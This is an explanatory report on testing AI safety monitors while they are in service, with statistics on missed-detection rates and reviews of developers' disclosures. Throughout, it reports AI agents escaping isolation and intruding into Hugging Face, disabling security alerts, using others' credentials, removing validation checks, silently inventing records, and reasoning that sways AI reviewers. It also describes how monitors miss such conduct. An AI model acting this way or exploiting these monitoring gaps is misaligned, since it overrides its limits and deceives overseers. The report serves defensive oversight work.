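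Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake. OpenAI's row counts alerts, Snowflake's counts alerts that people confirmed, and METR's counts incidents regardless of how they were found. An alert about an agent exceeding its permissions also has little in common with one about a question on nerve gas. A company would also report more cases if it had a better monitor or were more honest.

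### Misses

None of these records gives a missed detection rate. To illustrate the difficulty with Snowflake's figures, suppose its monitor flagged only the 610 sessions and raised no alarm in another 100,000. The next table shows how the missed detection rate would depend on what happened in those 100,000.

| Violations that raised no alarm | Violations caught | Missed detection rate |
|---|---|---|
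| 1 | 21 | 5% |
| 21 | 21 | 50% |
| 100 | 21 | 83% |

The published figures would be the same in all three cases. Even in the worst case, only one unflagged session in 1,000 contains a violation, so a person who read a few dozen of them would probably find no violations.

OpenAI said in March that it could not yet measure how much its monitor missed. In October it published a comparison of models as monitors, in which GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than two related models, partly because the company had written the monitor's instructions with Sol in mind. According to Diario TI, the publication gives no numerical detection rates. In *How we measure alignment*, from 3 December, the company again says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

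OpenAI's March figures contained no case of the highest severity, and they may well have been accurate for coding agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were doing a different kind of work, which the monitors did not cover, so the March figures were little evidence of how those agents would behave.

People who search the records after an incident can miss things too. METR analysed what the agents had done in July with help from AI models similar to those involved in the incident. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said this analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and called it "very credulous". A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought could be swayed in the same way and record a harmful session as harmless.

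Changes in alert numbers over time are also hard to interpret. Alerts may fall after an update because the model behaves better or the signal is weaker, as with Astra's fewer flags, or because employees gave the new model easier work. If alerts rise, the company may just have switched on monitoring in more places. OpenAI says that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate its comparisons between models.

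Developers also choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, commits the company to disclosing such cases and was released with six reports, but the framework is voluntary. OpenAI set the terms of METR's inquiry into the July incident and limited it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents' activity had gone on for two months. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the right to redact the public summary of the separate review of its monitors.

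Some of OpenAI's disclosures are more credible because they are embarrassing. A company has little reason to invent an evaluation run without monitors or a pager it had to switch off. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention since it restored access to the long-running model. That is weaker evidence, because OpenAI would say the same if the monitor had missed one.

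## Testing an AI monitor while it is in service

A monitor that raises no alarms may have crashed, may never have received the sessions containing violations, or may have processed those sessions without detecting the violations. Developers can test for each of these faults while the monitor is in service, but every test misses some of them.

| Test | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
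| Heartbeat | A monitor that has crashed or lost its connection | A running monitor that judges badly |
| Matching sessions run against sessions reviewed | Sessions that never reached the monitor | Sessions that reached it and got the wrong verdict |
| Planted test cases | Blindness to violations of the planted kind, and alerts that reach nobody | Blindness to other kinds of violation |
| Replay of recorded incidents | Blindness to a failure that has already happened | Failures that nobody has recorded |
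| Random review of unflagged sessions | Recurring violations that the monitor passes | Rare violations, and any that the reviewer can't recognise either |
| Comparison with an independent channel | Missed violations that left evidence elsewhere | Missed violations that left no other evidence |

### Heartbeats and session counts

A heartbeat is a short signal that a monitor sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. Suppose the retailer's mail monitor sends one every minute, and a timer on a separate machine stops the mail after three minutes without one. A crash then goes unnoticed for at most three minutes. The timer needs its own machine because a fault that stops the monitor could otherwise stop the timer too.

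A stuck monitor might keep sending heartbeats, like the stuck processor in an engine controller, so it is better to send each heartbeat only after the monitor has returned a verdict on a message. Even if the monitor is working, its alerts may not reach anyone. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which an agent disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because the agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. A monitor whose alerts had been cut off this way could still judge every session correctly and send every heartbeat.

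To find sessions that the monitor never received, the developer needs to compare a list of the sessions that ran with a list of those the monitor reviewed. The first list has to come from another source, such as the servers that run the model, because the monitor can't list a session it never received. The developer needs to match the sessions' identifiers because equal totals can hide a gap. If 10,000 sessions ran and the monitor returned 10,000 verdicts, it may still have reviewed 500 sessions twice and another 500 not at all. The comparison should also include how much of each session the monitor read.

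Matching requires no judgement about what the sessions contain, so an ordinary program can do it every hour. In July, before the Hugging Face incident, it would have shown many evaluation sessions without verdicts, provided that the list of sessions covered all use of the models and not just the workloads OpenAI had chosen to monitor. Matching might also have exposed the gaps in coverage that outside reviewers found that summer.

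### Planted test cases

Suppose the retailer plants 300 improper disclosures and the monitor catches them all. If the monitor's true missed detection rate for such cases is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the monitor misses 1% of cases like these, it has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300, and a higher miss rate makes that chance smaller. A perfect score therefore lets the retailer conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For a perfect score on *n* cases, this upper limit is about 3/*n*. If the monitor misses one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

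The test cases must be independent, like the examples used to set a threshold. Ten disclosures, each reworded 30 times, might provide little more evidence than ten cases, and a perfect score on ten cases only puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 26%. The cases must also resemble real traffic in ways that affect the monitor, such as length. A test of only short cases would not have revealed the weakness of the Gemini probe that missed nearly every attack in very long requests.

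Planting a few cases every day works well for detecting a sudden breakdown. If an update raises the miss rate from 1% to 30%, ten planted cases have a 97% chance of producing at least one miss on the first day. Daily planting is much less useful for detecting slow deterioration. At a miss rate of 3%, ten cases produce a miss on about one day in four, compared with one day in ten at 1%, so it would take weeks to tell the two rates apart.

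A planted case should go all the way from the agent's mail queue to the person who would receive the alert. The retailer can use an invented customer and an address it owns, so that a miss does no harm. The retailer's records must label the case as a test, but the monitor must not have access to that label. Afterwards, someone must confirm that the monitor is operating normally again, because a test can disable the device it tests, as happened at Buncefield.

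Unlike a flame detector, a monitor built on a language model might recognize that a case is staged. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in synthetic data and tool responses, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. That finding was about models under evaluation, but a monitor might respond to the same cues. If it flags a planted case partly because the case looks staged, its score will be too high.

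One remedy is to build test cases from real work. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them, while a separate language model simulates the responses of any software tools. OpenAI uses this method to compare models rather than monitors, and warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal the test. A developer could adapt the method to test a monitor by inserting a violation into a real session, so that less of the material is artificial and could give the test away.

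People also tend to plant the violations they have already thought of. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for violations that people haven't thought of. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, observes what the model does and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would detect the same behaviour. The calculation for 300 planted cases doesn't apply to an auditor's results, because an auditor looks for failures rather than drawing a random sample. The results can prove that a blind spot exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often it matters.

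### Replaying recorded incidents

In OpenAI's replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the July agents' first escape. A replay like this can confirm that a known gap has closed, and repeating it after every update would show whether the gap had reopened. But a replay is a poor guide to how the monitors would perform in the next incident.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used its findings to improve its monitor's recall, the share of violations it catches, for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The improvement was useful for investigating what the agents had done, but a monitor's success on behaviour it was adjusted to recognise shows little about how well it would catch other behaviour. The monitors in the October replay also came after the investigation, so their designers knew what the July agents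 had done.

The replay also covers only one incident. By the arithmetic for planted cases, catching one incident out of one rules out only a miss rate above 95%. The agents took many suspicious steps, but they were related, shared information and often pursued the same aims, so their steps shouldn't count as hundreds of independent examples.

Replaying only the incident doesn't measure false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every session would have passed this test. The result would be more informative if developers mixed the incident records with ordinary sessions from the same weeks and counted all the alerts.

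Finally, a replay shows when an alert would have gone out, but not how people would have responded. OpenAI believes there would have been enough time to interrupt the agents, according to NDTV Profit. But in late May an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected service repaired and the evaluations resumed.

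Developers can reduce the effect of hindsight by testing the monitor on incidents they did not use to tune it. With ten recorded incidents, they could tune the monitor on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they had tested it on each incident once. This would still test the monitor only on incidents that somebody had noticed. The escape that OpenAI's monitors flagged in September is better evidence than the replay, because nobody could have adjusted the monitors to that escape beforehand.

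### Random review of what the monitor passed

Planted cases and replays test for known kinds of violation, while a random sample of unflagged sessions can also contain kinds nobody has imagined. For this reason, OpenAI forwards a random 5% of the traffic that its activation probes don't flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment.

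If a violation that the probes miss keeps recurring, the chance that the sample includes at least one of *k* occurrences is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

At a 5% sampling rate, the chance that at least one occurrence of a violation is sampled reaches one half at 14 occurrences and 95% at 59. The next reviewer must then recognise the violation. If it has an independent 50% chance of recognising each occurrence it reads, the effective sampling rate falls to 2.5% and the required numbers of occurrences roughly double. If it never recognises this kind of violation, it will miss every occurrence, however many there are.

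With a smaller sample, it takes far longer to find an incident. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that for part of its internal traffic, Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample. That part included the incidents in which its models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Even if there had been ten such sessions, the chance that the sample included at least one would have been only 2%.

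| Share of sessions sampled | Occurrences for an even chance of detection | Occurrences for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, reviewer recognises every violation | 14 | 59 |
| 5%, reviewer recognises half | 28 | 119 |
| 0.2%, reviewer recognises every violation | 347 | 1,497 |

The table counts occurrences, which could take an afternoon or several years to accumulate. A sample is therefore good at detecting a frequent minor fault, such as an agent regularly opening files it doesn't need. If a single occurrence would do serious damage, a 5% sample gives very little protection, because it will miss that occurrence 19 times out of 20.

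Random review can also provide an estimate of the missed detection rate, which none of the published records contains. Suppose the retailer's monitor has caught 60 real violations and passed 100,000 other messages. Reviewers read a random 5,000 of the passed messages and find two violations. Scaling up by 20 gives an estimate of 40 missed violations out of 100 in total, a missed detection rate of 40%. Because the reviewers found only two violations, the 95% range is wide, at roughly 5 to 144 missed violations, or a rate of about 7% to 71%.

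Even if the retailer reads 5,000 messages and finds no violations, the monitor could still be missing almost half of all violations. If the monitor had missed 59, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them was in the sample, so the retailer can only be confident that the monitor missed fewer than about 59.

OpenAI's 5% sample goes to a model-based reviewer first, so it compares the probes with another monitor rather than with ground truth. The sample also leaves out internal Codex use and the training of frontier models, which bypass the probes. For these workloads, a sample of the traffic that the reviewer passes would be more useful. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic as one way it evaluates the system.

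### Comparison with logs, staff reports and users' reactions

An independent channel is a source of evidence that doesn't pass through the monitor. The July incident shows how useful such channels can be when no monitor is running. Besides what staff had noticed in May, OpenAI describes an outage on 4 July, when the agents' heavy activity made an internal software service unavailable. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. On 19 July a security alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to the agents, and the company linked them to the intrusion the next day. None of these signs depended on a model's written reasoning, but for weeks nobody connected them.

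A developer can make this comparison routinely by starting from the network logs. For every outgoing connection without a permitted purpose, a program finds the session that made it and checks whether the monitor flagged that session. If it didn't, either the monitor missed a violation or the rule about permitted connections is too strict. OpenAI's layered system checks the logs last, so starting from them would reveal violations that the earlier layers missed, though only those that involve the network.

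Staff reports cover a wider range of behaviour. In March, OpenAI disclosed that it had checked its coding-agent monitor against incidents that employees had reported. If the monitor flagged 16 of 20 reported incidents, its estimated detection rate is 80%. Even if it flagged all 20, the true miss rate for such incidents could be as high as 14%.

The more serious problem is that people tend to notice the same violations as the monitor. Suppose there are 100 blatant violations and 900 subtle ones, and the monitor catches 95% of the blatant and 30% of the subtle. Employees notice and report 20 of the blatant violations and none of the subtle ones. The monitor has flagged about 19 of those 20, so its detection rate appears to be 95%, but it has caught only 365 of the 1,000 violations, or 36.5%. Staff reports are therefore good evidence of a miss when the monitor didn't flag the incident, but weak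 evidence that the monitor performs well when it did.

Users can provide evidence of misbehaviour without filing a report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows when the user may have meant only certain cells. Because the request was ambiguous, a monitor that read the code beforehand might not have flagged it. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the program and complained of losing data.

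Reviewers find more violations per hour by reading conversations in which users became unhappy than by reading random ones. But they can't use those conversations to estimate how common violations are overall, because the sample leaves out contented users, including those who got what they wanted because an agent broke the rules.

### Monitors with similar blind spots

The reviewer that checks a sample, the program that writes planted cases and the monitor may all be language models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Models from one developer are likely to share much of their training data and to have been trained in similar ways. They may therefore find the same cases hard, accept the same excuse for a forbidden action or lack the same technical knowledge.

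Blind spots shared by a monitor and the model that checks it are a common-cause failure, and they also distort tests of the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 violations, and a second model reads everything the monitor passed. If the second model recognises 80% of the remaining 20, only four go undetected. If it has exactly the same blind spots as the monitor, it finds none of the 20, and the developer may conclude that the monitor misses nothing. Tests that use planted violations written by a model can fail in the same way, because the model may not produce violations that it wouldn't recognise.

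Developers can measure some of the overlap in what two monitors miss by giving both the same planted cases. If each misses 20 out of 200 and their mistakes are independent, about two cases should get past both. If 15 get past both, the second monitor adds little, even though it catches 90% of the cases on its own. This comparison should include cases written by people or by models from another developer.

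Using a different kind of model as the monitor may mean using a weaker one, because the strongest monitor available may be a close relative of the agent it watches. Sheahan found that more capable models were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms, but according to Diario TI, Anthropic's internal monitors are weaker models than the agents they monitor. A weaker monitor may fail to understand what a stronger agent is doing, while a strong one may share the agent's weaknesses. A developer with both kinds of monitor can run them on the same cases and compare which violations each one misses, as Anthropic did when it combined a probe with a classifier.

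### Who checks the checker

If a second model checks the monitor, something has to check the second model, and so on. People can't end this chain by reading everything themselves. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into the July incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files on their message board. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them. METR used AI instead, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and had doubts about the results.

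People can test the checker by reviewing a random sample of its verdicts. If a reviewer reads 59 verdicts and agrees with all of them, the checker's error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. A sample of 59 is enough whether the checker has issued 10,000 verdicts or 10 million. When violations are rare, nearly all the sampled verdicts will concern harmless sessions, so the reviewer also needs a separate set of known violations to measure how many the checker misses.

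Outside evaluators can provide some of that checking. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that evaluators work inside the company and test separate claims about its monitors, including that they cover all internal use, would detect an agent acting on its own, and are trustworthy. But evaluators may depend on the developer's word. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published the summary of their review, according to The Straits Times. Diario TI reports that METR said in its original notice that OpenAI had fixed every weakness, then corrected the notice a week later because one fix was still in progress.

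At some point the chain of checks should reach one simple enough for people to understand completely. In the engine controller, a small chip and the main processor test each other, so nobody needs a third computer as complex as the first. An AI company can use a program that matches session identifiers and a timer that stops the work when a heartbeat is missing. Neither uses a language model, so a persuasive explanation can't sway them. Both should run on separate machines, with credentials the agents don't have, so that an agent can't change them.

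Physical or network barriers are also simple in this sense, because they don't depend on anybody recognising a suspicious plan. In October, OpenAI announced that it would isolate the training of its most advanced models from the internet, according to Diario TI. But the July agents were already supposed to be isolated, and they got out through a software service that had internet access. A barrier therefore needs a self-test too. A program inside the isolated environment could regularly try to reach an outside server that the company controls, and stop the work if it gets a reply. OpenAI says it is investing in automated tests that continuously run simulated attacks against its isolation.

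Such checks cover only a few properties. A count can show that a monitor reviewed every session, and a blocked connection can keep data inside a building, but neither can detect a misleading answer to a customer. To detect one, the retailer still needs a monitor that can interpret language, and people who regularly read some of the messages it lets through.
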